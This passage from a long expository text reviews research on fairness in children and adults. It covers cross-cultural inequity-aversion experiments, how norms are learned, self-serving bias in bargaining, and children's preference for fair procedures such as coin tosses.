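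Comparing these bonobos to the children in Boston has another problem. A bonobo that kept the tube in the first experiment lost its own carrot, but its partner still had the grape. Like the child whose partner already had four Skittles, it could only widen the gap by refusing. It may have refused in protest or out of frustration, but it wasn't giving up food to make things equal. Protest could still be useful to a cooperative animal. Radovanović and colleagues point out that an individual that notices it is being treated worse can look for better partners.

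Both experiments tested only the reaction to getting less. Blake and colleagues (2015), who compared children from seven societies, note that an aversion to getting more is rarer in animals and may exist only in humans. *Young children, but not chimpanzees* found neither reaction in nine chimpanzees, using the same method for apes and children.

Humans are as closely related to bonobos as to chimpanzees. If bonobos object to getting less and chimpanzees don't, the common ancestor of all three may have had the reaction and chimpanzees lost it, or humans and bonobos may have evolved it separately. The samples are too small to show which happened, or even to be confident that the two species differ. Testing whether bonobos share the children's reaction would require giving them a red handle, so that refusing a carrot also took away the neighbour's grape.

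## How culture and learning shape the reaction to having more

Most 8-year-olds in Boston threw away four candies rather than have more than another child. If children everywhere started doing this at about the same age, American homes and schools could hardly be the reason.

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested this with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. They again used the inequity game, giving each decider equal offers as well as either 1-4 or 4-1 offers. The last two columns of the table show whether children refused the unequal offers more often than the equal ones.

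| Country | Where the children lived | Pairs | Refused to get less | Refused to get more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Antigonish, a small university town | 96 | Yes | Yes |
| India | Farming villages in Andhra Pradesh | 104 | Yes | No |
| Mexico | A Maya-speaking farming village | 68 | Yes | No |
| Peru | Villages around San Pedro de Saño | 149 | Yes | No |
| Senegal | Dakar, a city of 3 million | 128 | Yes | No |
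| Uganda | Farming villages near Fort Portal | 114 | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Boston | 207 | Yes | Yes |

The age at which children began to refuse the smaller share varied from 4–6 years in the United States and Canada to about 10 in Mexico. In the three countries where children also refused the larger share, they began to do so several years later.

### A second look at the recordings

A child might accept a 4-1 split because she likes it, or because she pulls the green handle before thinking about it. To separate these possibilities, Amir, Melnikoff and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Signatures of Inequity Aversion in Children Across Seven Societies*, went back to videos of the sessions and timed the children's choices. They then fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence for and against accepting. The child pulls a handle when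 the total reaches a threshold. A strong preference moves the total quickly in one direction, while a low threshold produces fast choices made with little thought. Preference and threshold affect response times differently, so the model can estimate them separately.

American children had the lowest threshold, and Canadian and Senegalese children had the highest. But the differences in what children refused came mainly from their preferences. By ages 10 to 12, children in all six countries with usable data preferred equality to getting less, and the countries no longer differed reliably in this. Only the American and Canadian children of that age reliably preferred equality to getting more.

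Some of these details are less certain than they appear in the table. Ugandan children of 7 to 9 preferred equality to getting more, but the 10- to 12-year-olds did not reliably do so. In Mexico, the 4- to 6-year-olds already preferred equality to getting less, which is hard to reconcile with an onset at about 10. Amir and colleagues also say that nobody collected data on Mexican 10- to 12-year-olds facing 1-4 offers, so the original estimate may come from a curve fitted to children of other ages. Neither result is firm, because the 68 Mexican pairs were split between two kinds of offer and several age groups.

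Also, a "no" in the last column means only that Blake and colleagues didn't detect a reaction, not that there was none. In the reanalysis, American and Canadian 10- to 12-year-olds differed reliably from those in Peru and Senegal, but not from those in India. The general finding that the reaction to getting more varies more between societies than the reaction to getting less is more secure than the list of three societies where children reacted to getting more.

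### Taught norms, trade and reputation

Western societies work hard to establish and enforce norms of equality, so children there may face pressure to adopt them early. This doesn't obviously explain why Ugandan children also refused to get more than a peer, a result that "kind of threw us", Peter Blake says in Boston University's *It's Not Fair!*. Blake and colleagues point out that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on their own norms. Researchers could check this by testing children in other Ugandan communities that have similar norms but different schools. If those children also refused to get more, Western teaching would be an unlikely cause.

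Blake and colleagues also consider trade as an explanation. In societies where people do more business with strangers, adults tend to give more equal shares in economic games, and their children may pick this up. However, two of the seven sites don't fit this explanation well. Dakar is a large city with plenty of trade, but its children didn't refuse the larger share. The Ugandan children did refuse it, although they came from villages of about 500 people where most adults grow much of their own food.

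Reputation could matter too. Western parents particularly encourage independence, which may lead children to worry earlier about their standing among their peers. A child might then turn down the larger share to show that she is a good partner, which would serve her own interests in the long run if other children wanted such partners. *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* describes an experiment that tested whether they do. The researchers expected 8- and 9-year-olds to favour partners who had refused an advantage, but the children tended to avoid them. A child could still refuse in the hope of looking good, but she would be misjudging how her peers tend to respond.

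Children in different places may also refuse for different reasons. When Amir and colleagues looked at how children explained their refusals, some had talked about equality and others about how they compared with the other child, and the mixture varied by country. The experiment where children could block unfair splits between two absent peers also hints at this. McAuliffe and colleagues found that when punishing selfishness meant giving something up, children in Canada and the United States did it less, whereas Ugandan children did it more. If that result holds up, the idea that children weigh fairness against candy may describe children in Boston much better than children in Fort Portal, Uganda.

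Blake and colleagues did not test foragers, horticulturalists or pastoralists, and adults in such societies vary widely in how they share. They also did not test anyone over 15. Children who accept the larger share at 12 may refuse it at 20, and Blake suggests that some societies may value this kind of fairness but expect it only of adults.

### Learning what people nearby think is right

The inequity game measures only one expression of fairness, and a child can share generously without throwing food away. Philippe Rochat and others (2009) compared 3- and 5-year-olds in seven cultures, and Blake and colleagues cite that study as part of the evidence that generosity generally increases with age. They also cite *Fair is not fair everywhere* (2015), by Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, among studies in which children from some non-Western societies shared more equally than Western children.

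The seven-society study didn't measure local norms, so it couldn't test whether children take their behaviour from those norms. Felix Warneken, who worked on the study, told Boston University that the team had "no in-depth understanding of cultural patterns".

In a 2020 study, Bailey House, Joan Silk and an international team measured norms in eight societies and had players choose between a generous and a selfish option. They found that what people in a society judged to be the correct norm predicted how generously its adults behaved. According to ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019), children in the different societies begin to adopt the norms of the adults around them during the same period of development, even though the norms differ.

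In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach with 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and the Shuar communities of Ecuador, who hunt and grow crops. In one task, children accepted or refused uneven divisions of candy. The researchers also asked 163 other children and 86 adults what the right thing to do was. Younger children in all five societies mostly acted in their own interest. In middle childhood, their behaviour and their ideas about what was right tended to move towards the norms of their own community.

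Some children refused an unfair advantage. Shuar children instead focused on avoiding waste, and Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* reports that this matched what their communities valued. Dorsa Amir, who led the work, says, "these behaviors aren't breaking a norm, they are the norm".

Refusing a 4-1 split in the inequity game destroys all five candies, so a child who has learned that waste is wrong has a moral reason to accept it. A greedy child would accept it too. Researchers could tell the two apart by letting the child give the extra candies to the other child instead of throwing everything away.

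The evidence about norms comes from 86 adults in five communities, or about 17 in each. That is enough to detect a large difference between the Shuar and Americans, but it gives only a rough idea of what either group believes.

Some evidence from foragers has appeared since 2015. *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children* reports a game with 179 children aged 3 to 18 in the Philippines. Each child got five candies and decided whether to keep each one or give it to someone they chose. Children shared far more in some camps than in others, and the only strong predictor was how cooperative the adults in the camp were on average. A child's age and the cooperativeness of their own parents made little difference.

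Agta children may learn to share from the whole camp. But camps may also differ in how much food they have or how long people stay, and either difference could make both adults and children more generous. Separating learning from these shared circumstances requires an experiment that changes what the children see.

*Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* reports an experiment that placed children in an unfamiliar social setting. By middle childhood, they quickly worked out how people there behaved and guessed how the same people would behave in situations the children hadn't seen. They then followed these norms in a social dilemma, where what is best for one person conflicts with what is best for the group, but only in that setting. This shows that children can learn a norm quickly, but following it in only one setting is closer to obeying a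 local rule than to acquiring a dislike of having more.

### The step from universal to innate

One simple argument from cross-cultural results is that whatever all children do is innate and whatever only some of them do is learned. Blake, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, calls children's refusals of the smaller share in all seven societies evidence of "a potential universal bias". He says the pattern for the larger share suggests that the aversion to having more is a product of cultural differences, "and thus learned". *Children across societies punish unfairness* similarly takes the early appearance of a behaviour across diverse cultures as some evidence that it is "a core part of being human".

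But a behaviour can be universal because children everywhere get the same lesson. People in every known society cook, for example, and all of them had to learn how. Nearly all children compete with siblings or playmates, and they may discover that those who put up with less keep getting less. Blake and colleagues argue that children so consistently come to refuse a disadvantage because it benefits them in the long run, whatever the local norms are. If so, children could also learn to do this anywhere. The reanalysis found a reliable preference at ages 4 to 6 only in the United States and Mexico, so children had time to learn it.

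A trait that varies between societies may still be unlearned, because unlearned traits can depend on conditions. People's skin darkens more in sunny places than in cloudy ones, for example, though tanning isn't learned. Similarly, children in all seven societies might have an unlearned dislike of being ahead that some of them override because food is scarce or waste is shameful. Blake and colleagues found the same pattern with more and less valuable treats, which makes it less likely that some children just wanted the candy more, but doesn't rule out a norm against waste.

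The norm may also be learned while the ability to learn it is innate. The researchers who put children in an unfamiliar setting favour the norm psychology hypothesis, which holds that evolution gave people special mechanisms for acquiring, following and enforcing local norms. An American child and a Shuar child could then use the same inherited mechanisms to reach opposite decisions about a 4-1 split. Something similar may be true of helping. *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* (Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the children helped in different ways.

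The infant evidence, which Surian and colleagues themselves treat with caution, can't supply the missing evidence. Even if infants have an innate expectation about how things are divided between two giraffes, a child's objection to her own smaller share could still be learned.

The best reason to think that children learn to refuse the larger share is that their behaviour moves towards what people around them consider right. This is much stronger evidence than variation between countries alone. Evidence that exposure to someone else's standard makes people refuse advantages they used to accept would be stronger still.

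### Learning to turn down the larger share

Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) tried this with adults in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others’ preferences*. In each of two experiments, 200 Americans recruited online played the ultimatum game, which works like the inequity game except that another player proposes the split, here of a dollar. The proposals actually came from the researchers and gave the participant about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 cents.

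Participants first responded to each kind of offer five times and rated the fairness of some of the offers. They then made decisions on behalf of another player, the "Teacher", and after each decision they saw what the Teacher would have preferred. Half the participants had a Teacher who wanted to refuse only offers that gave the Teacher less than the proposer. The others had a Teacher who also wanted to refuse offers that gave the Teacher more. Finally, participants played for themselves again.

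People whose Teacher disliked both kinds of inequality became more willing to refuse an advantage. Compared with the other group, their refusals rose by 10 percentage points more for offers of 70 cents and by 15 points more for offers of 90 cents. The larger difference is less than one extra refusal per person in five offers. The Teacher also changed what they called fair. On a seven-point scale, their fairness ratings of these two offers fell by about 0.9 and 1.0 points more than the other group's.

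By contrast, participants already refused many offers that gave them less before the lesson, and they refused even more afterward. This increase was similar in both groups, as expected, since both Teachers rejected such offers. But because no group had a Teacher who tolerated disadvantage, the experiments can't show which kind of aversion is easier to teach.

Participants also seem to have learned the Teacher's general attitude, and not just which button to press for each offer. Zhang and colleagues modelled this with a version of the Fehr-Schmidt formula that measures an advantage from an even split of 50 cents. If the Teacher gets x cents, with x above 50, accepting is worth

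x − β(x − 50)

and the Teacher refuses when β > x/(x − 50). For an offer of 70 cents, that means a β above 3.5, but for 90 cents a β above 2.25 is enough. Someone who has seen the Teacher refuse 70 cents should therefore expect the Teacher to refuse 90 as well. In the second experiment, participants got no feedback on offers of 90 cents, yet those whose Teacher disliked having more still came to refuse them more often. The difference between the groups was 12 points.

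As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, some of the difference between the groups could have come from participants learning to accept advantageous offers, because the other Teacher accepted them. In the first experiment, though, refusals of these offers changed reliably only in the group whose Teacher disliked them. In an earlier experiment on disadvantageous offers, people's refusals hardly changed when the Teacher's preferences were random. A control group without a Teacher and a test some weeks later would still be useful.

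These results make it more plausible that children learn from other people to refuse the larger share, but adults are a poor stand-in for children who haven't yet learned the norm. The participants lived in a country where many 8-year-olds already refuse the larger share. The Teacher may have reminded them of a norm they knew, or made it feel acceptable to act on it, but a 5-year-old would have to learn it. The experiment also differed from the children's game in that a participant who refused 90 cents was punishing a stranger for being generous.

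Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation* reports that McAuliffe's team is comparing how the examples set by adults and peers influence children's fairness in four of the five countries from the 2026 study. If children who used to accept 4-1 splits began refusing them after watching an adult refuse, and still refused them weeks later with nobody to copy, that would be better evidence of learning than any comparison between countries.

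## When self-interest changes the judgement of what is fair

People can pick up a new view of what is fair from someone else, as the adults with a Teacher did, but a personal stake can also change their view. The children in the sticker study kept more than the share they had called fair. Someone whose judgement has shifted believes that what he keeps is fair, so reminding him to be fair may only encourage him.

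When Ana takes 8 of the 12 sweets after raking twice as many leaves as Ben, she may be breaking her own norm of equal shares. Or she may sincerely believe that the sweets should be divided according to work, even though she would have thought equal shares were fair if Ben had raked more.

### Choosing the rule or the facts

Ana can change her mind so easily because equality and equity are both defensible. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, describe an experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which a second defensible rule caused trouble. Two people had to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets, which set each person's chance of winning a prize. Splitting the tickets 50-50 is the obvious answer. But in one version, the first player's prize was $20 and the second player's was only $5. A 50-50 split then gives them equal chances,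 while a 20-80 split gives them equal expected winnings:

0.2 × $20 = 0.8 × $5 = $4

The player with the $20 prize argued for equal chances, and the player with the $5 prize argued for equal winnings. Pairs failed to agree more often when the $5 player knew about both prizes.

Thompson and Loewenstein suggest that self-interest may also lead people to take in the facts differently, remember more of the ones that help them, or give those more weight. Ben might not notice how long Ana spent raking, might forget it, or might think it matters less than his bringing the rakes.

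Some of these errors have causes other than self-interest. Ross and Sicoly found that when spouses each estimate their own share of the housework, the two estimates usually add up to more than 100 per cent. But spouses also overestimated their responsibility for bad things, such as arguments, so they may simply find their own actions easier to remember.

### Fair pay for seven hours and ten

Messick and Sentis avoided the problem of memory in 1979 by telling people exactly how much each person had worked. They asked people to imagine that one person had worked for 7 hours and been paid $25, and that another had worked for 10 hours. On average, people thought $35.24 was fair pay for the 10 hours when they imagined working them themselves, and $30.29 when they imagined the other person had. The two cases differ only in who worked longer, so the $4.95 gap shows that these judgements fail the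 swap test.

Equity, meaning the same hourly rate for both people, would give the harder worker 25 × 10/7, or $35.71, while equal pay would give her $25. People therefore set their own pay almost exactly at the equitable amount, but set the other person's about halfway between the two amounts. They may have been looking for a compromise, but the average would be almost the same if half of them had chosen equity and the other half equality. The second explanation fits Messick and Sentis's suggestion that people who work less are more inclined to favour equality.

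Nobody stood to gain from these answers, so deliberate lying is less likely, but people may think differently when the money is real. In a 1974 experiment by Van Avermaet, which Thompson and Loewenstein also describe, participants spent either 45 or 90 minutes on a questionnaire and completed either three or six sections. The experimenter told them how much another person had done and gave them $7 in change, with an envelope for sending the other person's share. Those who had done twice as much on both measures kept $4.68, when equity would have given them $4.67. Those who had done half as much kept $3.33, when equity would have given them $2.33 and equality $3.50.

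The amounts an impartial person keeps in the two positions have to add up to $7, whatever rule she prefers. If her rule gives the harder worker s dollars, she keeps s in one position and 7 − s in the other:

s + (7 − s) = 7

The averages in this experiment add up to $8.01. But Thompson and Loewenstein point out that nobody had told the participants to take a *fair* share. Some of them may have known what was fair and wanted more.

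### One accident, two sides

A series of experiments tested whether people in legal disputes believe their own claims or are bluffing. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same material and then tried to settle. If they failed, the plaintiff got whatever a real judge had awarded after reading the same case. Before negotiating, each participant guessed the judge's award and was rewarded for coming close, so exaggerating would have made a reward less likely. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the plaintiffs' guesses were still almost twice as high as the defendants' on average.

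Guessing what a judge will decide isn't quite the same as judging what is fair, because a plaintiff could be too optimistic about the judge without changing her mind about what she deserves. But the guesses do suggest that people sincerely saw the case differently.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) told some people which side they were on before they read the case and told others afterwards. Everyone knew their side by the time they negotiated and had the same reason to bluff, so any difference between the groups should come from how they had read the material. Pairs who knew their sides while reading were less likely to reach a settlement.

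Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. They call their replication successful, which seems generous because their own Bayesian analysis, which compared the original effect with no effect, favoured no effect. It is still fairly clear that the two sides of a dispute come to see it differently, but less clear how much it helps to read the case before knowing one's side.

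Thompson and Loewenstein had earlier asked people directly what was fair. In their first experiment, 42 business students negotiated a wage in pairs, as a union and a company. Each privately wrote down what would look like a fair wage to a neutral third party, knowing that this answer wouldn't affect their grade. Students on the union side wrote $10.61 on average, and those on the company side wrote $10.46. The 15-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union in the exercise. Each extra 10 cents of disagreement was associated with a strike about 1.4 days longer.

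In their second experiment, 180 people played either the teachers or the school board in a dispute over teachers' salaries. Some pairs also read about the past year, including benefits the board had given the teachers and hardships the teachers had suffered. A separate group of readers had judged that this information favoured neither side. Even so, people playing the teachers thought a fair salary was $25,273 if they had read it and $25,122 if they hadn't. Reading it made no reliable difference to what people playing the board thought was fair.

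After negotiating, participants remembered more facts in favour of their own side (4.2 on average) than in favour of the other side (3.5), though they didn't rate their own side's facts as more important. Thompson and Loewenstein therefore think selective memory is the most likely explanation. But it can't explain much of the disagreement. By their equations, a teacher and a board member who each remembered as many facts for the other side as for their own would still have disagreed by $310. Thompson and Loewenstein also tested memory only after the negotiation, so people may have remembered those facts because they had been relying on them. Hippel and Hoeppner, by contrast, attribute the failures to settle to the weight people gave legal arguments, and Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise blame selective evaluation of information.

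People can correct the bias, but not just by knowing about it. *Creating Convergence* describes earlier work in which telling people about the bias changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Babcock and colleagues then had some participants list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The two sides' guesses differed by an average of $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others. Of the pairs that listed weaknesses, 1 of 23 failed to settle, compared with 9 of 26 of the others.

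Some of this improvement may have come from a hint in the instructions, which also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants that judges often award more than defendants expect. Participants could have followed that hint without thinking any harder about the case. A cleaner test would have participants list the weaknesses of their case without the hint.

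### Typists and checkers

The accident case is complicated, so people can disagree about many points. DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Equity or equality?*, used a much simpler dispute, in which people only had to choose between two rules. Participants worked in pairs, copying out text. The Typist copied three paragraphs, and the Checker copied one of the same three. If their versions matched, they earned a reward, which the Typist could either split equally or divide in proportion to the work, taking 75 per cent.

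In the first experiment, with 90 participants, 81 per cent of Typists took the larger share, according to The Statesman, a student newspaper at Stony Brook University. Typists rated the proportional split as fairer and more moral, while Checkers said the same of the equal split. The researchers had assigned the roles at random, so these views didn't reflect lasting differences in character.

In the second experiment, participants rated the two rules before and after learning their roles. According to Newswise's *People change their moral values to benefit themselves over others* (2014), their views moved within minutes towards whichever rule paid them more.

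In the third experiment, both partners copied one paragraph, so neither rule justified giving the Typist 75 per cent. Only 22 per cent of Typists took that share, and Typists no longer shifted their moral ratings in their own favour. Their self-interest was as strong as before, since the larger share was still on offer, but they no longer had a respectable rule to support taking it.

That result fits a broader claim by Bicchieri and Mercier in *Self-serving biases and public justifications in trust games*. They argue that when norms conflict, people favour the one that serves them as long as they can justify it in public, so at least some uninvolved people should find the justification reasonable. Their survey of third parties supported this. *The Flexible Fairness* describes a similar pattern in another task, where people gave more weight to what performance had earned when they had done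 better than when they had done worse.

Even so, the Typists may not have believed their own ratings. DeScioli and colleagues conclude that people want to persuade others that they are in the right, which people can try to do whether or not they believe it. Rewarding participants for guessing how an uninvolved person would rate the two rules, as in the accident experiments, would help to show whether they believe their own ratings.

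### What preschoolers do with merit

In *Young Children Consider Merit when Sharing Resources with Others*, Kanngiesser and Warneken (2012) tested whether children use merit when their own stickers are at stake. Eighteen 3-year-olds and eighteen 5-year-olds each played a fishing game with a puppet, hooking baskets out of a box to get the coins inside. In one round, the child got four coins and the puppet got two, and in the other, the reverse. After each round, the puppet left the room and the child privately divided six stickers between two bags.

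Stack and Romero-Rivas (2020) report in *Merit overrules theory of mind when young children share resources with others* that merit also matters when 3- and 4-year-olds share with a puppet. This is much earlier than in the classic timetable. Children kept more stickers when they had done more of the work, and the two ages didn't differ reliably.

The children also favoured themselves. On average, they kept reliably more than half after doing more of the work but about half after doing less. Adults in *Egocentric Fairness Perception* did much the same, keeping 64 per cent of the money after contributing more and 46 per cent after contributing less.

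An impartial child's two shares should add up to six stickers, for the same reason that an impartial adult's should add up to $7. The children's shares added up to 6.89 stickers on average, about 15 per cent more than six. The adults' shares exceeded $7 by about 14 per cent. The tasks are too different to conclude much from this similarity, but it gives no sign that adults are less biased than preschoolers.

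Only 3 of the 36 children in Kanngiesser and Warneken's study, all of them 5-year-olds, relied on merit when it benefited them and on equality when it didn't, although the averages suggest this pattern. Three 3-year-olds did the opposite, splitting the stickers equally after doing more work and keeping less than half after doing less. At least nine children kept more than half both times. Most of the children who took too much overall therefore seem to have taken extra whether they did more work or less, without switching rules to suit themselves.

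A second experiment makes this look even more likely for some of the youngest children. This time the child and the puppet always got the same number of coins, so three stickers each was the fair split by both merit and equality. The nine 3-year-old boys still kept reliably more than half. They had no rule that favoured them, and they may have known that they were taking too much.

Kanngiesser and Warneken made sure that the children remembered how many coins each player had collected, so the bias wasn't due to forgetting. But they measured what the children took, not what the children thought was fair, so their results can't show whether self-interest had changed the children's judgement. Children clearly behave in self-serving ways by age 3, but self-serving judgement may come later, because a child needs to know several rules, and when each applies, before she can pick the one that favours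 her. If so, children could get better at justifying a larger share in the same years that they become more willing to give one up.

Growing up may not remove the first self-centred reaction either. Epley, Morewedge and Keysar (2004), in *Perspective Taking in Children and Adults*, tracked the eyes of children and adults as they moved objects on the instructions of someone who couldn't see all the objects. The two groups were equally quick to look at an object that fitted the instruction only from their own point of view. The adults corrected themselves faster, so they reached for the wrong object less often.

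This was a test of understanding instructions in which participants had nothing to divide, so it is only indirect evidence of how people judge fairness. If people judge fairness the same way, adults start from their own side, as children do, and differ from them mainly in how well they correct for it. That would explain why listing the weaknesses of their own case, which gives people something to correct with, helped them so much more than hearing about the bias.

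### Does ambiguity let self-interest in?

Thompson and Loewenstein call complexity an "enabling condition" for self-serving judgement, because people can favour convenient arguments only when they have several to choose from. This would explain why children in the sticker study gave even-handed answers. Nobody had worked for the stickers, and the children knew nothing about what the other child needed, so half each was the obvious fair answer.

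The explanation isn't perfect even there. The children owned the stickers, which gave them a decent argument for keeping all four, but they hardly used it when saying what they should do. Perhaps 3- and 4-year-olds don't yet see ownership as an argument against sharing, or perhaps people need more than an available excuse before their judgement shifts.

The salary experiment gives mixed support. Background information made the teachers' side more biased, as the explanation predicts. But even without it, they thought $25,122 was fair, which is above the midpoint of $25,000. Some of the pairs without it faced unequal costs from a strike, which may have given them something else to argue about. Thompson and Loewenstein had expected the two sides to disagree least when the costs were equal, because splitting the difference would then look most natural. But they disagreed by $217 when the costs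 were equal, $164 when a strike cost the teachers more, and $404 when it cost the board more. Ambiguity may increase the bias without being necessary for it.

The third typing experiment is the best evidence that ambiguity is what allows self-interest to change judgements of fairness. But if almost everyone thinks it outrageous to take 75 per cent for half the work, their ratings may be too low to show a small self-serving shift. A better version would use a milder inequality, such as 55 per cent for half the work. If people who stood to gain sincerely came to think that split fair, even though everyone's work and need were equal, this explanation would be wrong.

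The fishing game could test the same idea in children. An experimenter would show a child two sets of coins and ask her how to divide the stickers fairly, then tell her which set was hers and ask again. She could earn a small prize for guessing what a child with no stake would say. If ambiguity matters, her second answer should favour her more than her first when the sets contain four and two coins, but not when they are equal. The shift should be larger in older children, who know more rules. It should also be larger if one player had started the day with no stickers, because need would then compete with merit and equality. If answers shifted just as far when the sets were equal, or if adding another rule made no difference, the explanation would be wrong.

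## Fair procedures, favouritism and the wish to appear fair

When two people each want to use the division rule that gives them more, they can toss a coin instead of agreeing on a rule. One of them will end up with less, but neither can influence the result. Someone who accepts a small share when a coin toss decides it, but would refuse the same share if a person chose it, seems to mind favouritism more than inequality.

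Prosocial World's *Fairness. What It Is, What It Isn't* (2014) sets out the psychologist Alex Shaw's view that children come to see inequality as acceptable as long as it doesn't involve partiality. Shaw also claims that people want to avoid *appearing* partial. The first claim could be true without the second, since a child might avoid favouritism even when nobody would notice it.

### The fifth eraser

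A child who gives away half her stickers may be acting out of fairness or just generosity. Shaw and Olson (2012), in *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity*, separated the two motives by making the fair choice wasteful. An experimenter gave two absent children two erasers each and had one left over. The child decided whether to give it to one of them or throw it in the bin. A generous child should give it to one of them, since nobody loses by it. Nylund (2020), in *Advantageous Inequity Aversion in 4–8-Year-Olds*, reports that 6- to 8-year-olds preferred to throw it away, while 3- to 5-year-olds chose at around chance level.

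In another of Shaw and Olson's experiments, the child was one of the two recipients, and 6- to 8-year-olds threw away an eraser they could have kept. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, repeated this with 120 Finnish children aged 4 to 8, and 92 of them threw the eraser away. Fourteen of the 24 four-year-olds kept it, but only one of the 24 eight-year-olds did. When there were four erasers for two other children, 95 of the 120 handed out the last two, one to each child, so the children didn't simply enjoy throwing things away.

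In the Fehr-Schmidt model, taking the fifth eraser is worth 3 − β to the child and throwing it away is worth 2, so she should throw it away only if β is above 1. She would be giving up one eraser to reduce her lead by one, which Fehr and Schmidt found implausible. Giving up the eraser may have been easier than it looks for some of the Finnish children, because they said afterwards that they hadn't realised they would keep the erasers, and one asked for confirmation that the bin wasn't real.

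In later experiments with about 500 children at a Chicago museum, the child and an absent boy called Mark each got one eraser, with one left over (Medical Xpress, 2016). When they could either take the extra eraser or throw it away, 4- to 6-year-olds tended to take it and 7- and 8-year-olds preferred to throw it away. A child who dislikes inequality and a child who dislikes favouritism would both throw it away, but a further result that Nylund reports helps to tell them apart. The older children were more willing than the younger ones to create a division that gave the other child more, but no more willing to accept getting less when somebody else had made the decision. A dislike of inequality as such can't explain that, because the shares are the same whoever decides.

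### When a wheel or a coin decides

The most direct test is to offer children a fair procedure with an unequal result. *Fairness as partiality aversion* reports experiments in which children aged 5 to 8 could either spin a wheel to decide which of two other children got an extra sticker, or throw the sticker away. Children of every age preferred to spin the wheel when it gave both recipients the same chance, even though one would end up with more. When the wheel favoured one recipient, the older children preferred to throw the sticker away, while the younger ones had no clear preference.

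In *Procedural justice in children* (2015), Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello gave each of 32 groups of three 5-year-olds three reward packages of different sizes and a wheel to decide who got which. Half the groups had a fair wheel, and the rest had one that gave the children unequal chances. The children spun the wheel with no experimenter in the room. They objected less to unequal results when the wheel was fair.

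In *The Development of a Preference for Procedural Justice for Self and Others*, Dunham, Durkin and Tyler (2018) studied 108 children aged 4 to 8 from private religious schools in Pennsylvania. The children first practised with a coin that had one red side and one blue side. Each child was then told that two recipients had one sticker each, and said what the experimenter should do with a third. When both recipients were strangers and a coin toss was available, hardly any child wanted to give the sticker directly to one of them.

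When the child was one of the recipients, age mattered more. The older half of the sample, about 7½ on average, chose a coin toss over simply getting the sticker in 83 per cent of trials. The younger half, just under 6 on average, did so in 60 per cent, which wasn't reliably different from chance.

The older children's choice is hard to explain if they cared only about who ended up with what. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, having two stickers to the other child's one is worth 2 − β, and the reverse is worth 1 − α. Tossing the coin gives each result half the time, so it beats taking the sticker only when

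1 − α > 2 − β, that is, when β − α > 1

A child who would rather win the toss than lose it should skip the toss and take the sticker. That includes any child who minds being ahead no more than being behind. The older children who chose the toss must therefore have cared about how they got the sticker, or about how taking it would look, unless they preferred the other child to have it.

The same experiment counts against the stronger claim that children don't mind inequality at all when the procedure is fair. When the older children could toss for the sticker or throw it away, they threw it away in 38 per cent of trials. When one absent child already had two stickers and another had one, 88 per cent of the older children gave the next sticker to the child with less instead of tossing for it. Dunham and colleagues suggest that a toss could count as partial here, because giving the sticker to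 the child with less would be certain to make the numbers equal. But a coin gives both children the same chance, so it passes the swap test. It seems simpler to say that older children care about both procedures and results.

Engelmann and Tomasello (2019) explain differently why procedures matter. They argue that children judge a division by its social meaning, and that children as young as 3 have a sense of fairness when they work together, because collaborating creates a sense of equal respect. On this view, a child can lose on a fair wheel without feeling that anyone has treated her as less important. This fits the results with wheels and coins as well as Shaw's account does, but the two accounts differ more over what happens in private. If unfairness is a form of disrespect, it wrongs the person who gets less even if no onlooker finds out, whereas a wish to appear impartial gives people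 no reason to be fair when there is nobody to impress.

### A coin tossed in private

*Children Develop a Veil of Fairness* (Shaw, Montinari and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Batson and two colleagues reported in 2002. Adults had to divide a good task and a bad task between themselves and another person. They could simply choose, or toss a coin in private and report the result. Half of them chose the good task for themselves. The other half tossed the coin, but most of these still gave themselves the good task. This looks more like cheating than a shift in what they sincerely thought was fair, because someone who has seen the coin come up against him can't easily believe he won.

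Shaw and colleagues adapted this for 566 children aged 6 to 11 in schools near Treviso, in Italy. The prizes were a coloured highlighter pencil and an ordinary pencil. Each child chose, in front of the experimenter, whether to take the prize they liked better or toss a coin. Those who chose the coin tossed it once, behind a screen, and wrote down the result themselves. Of the children who didn't toss, 89.5 per cent took the highlighter. Of those who did, 62.2 per cent reported winning it, when a fair coin would be expected to give it to about 50 per cent.

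So some children lied, but probably fewer than that comparison with adults might lead one to expect. Suppose every child who tossed wanted the highlighter, and every winner said so. If a fraction x of the losers lied, then

0.5 + 0.5x = 0.622

which makes x about 0.24. Roughly three-quarters of the losers therefore took the ordinary pencil when they could have claimed the highlighter without anyone knowing. The figure drops to about 60 per cent if a tenth of the children really preferred the ordinary pencil, as the choices of those who didn't toss suggest.

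Older children chose the coin more often (53.2 per cent of 9- to 11-year-olds, compared with 36.9 per cent of 6- to 8-year-olds), but the two groups reported winning about equally often (63.0 and 60.7 per cent). Shaw and colleagues conclude that the wish to appear fair grows with age, while the willingness to cheat stays the same.

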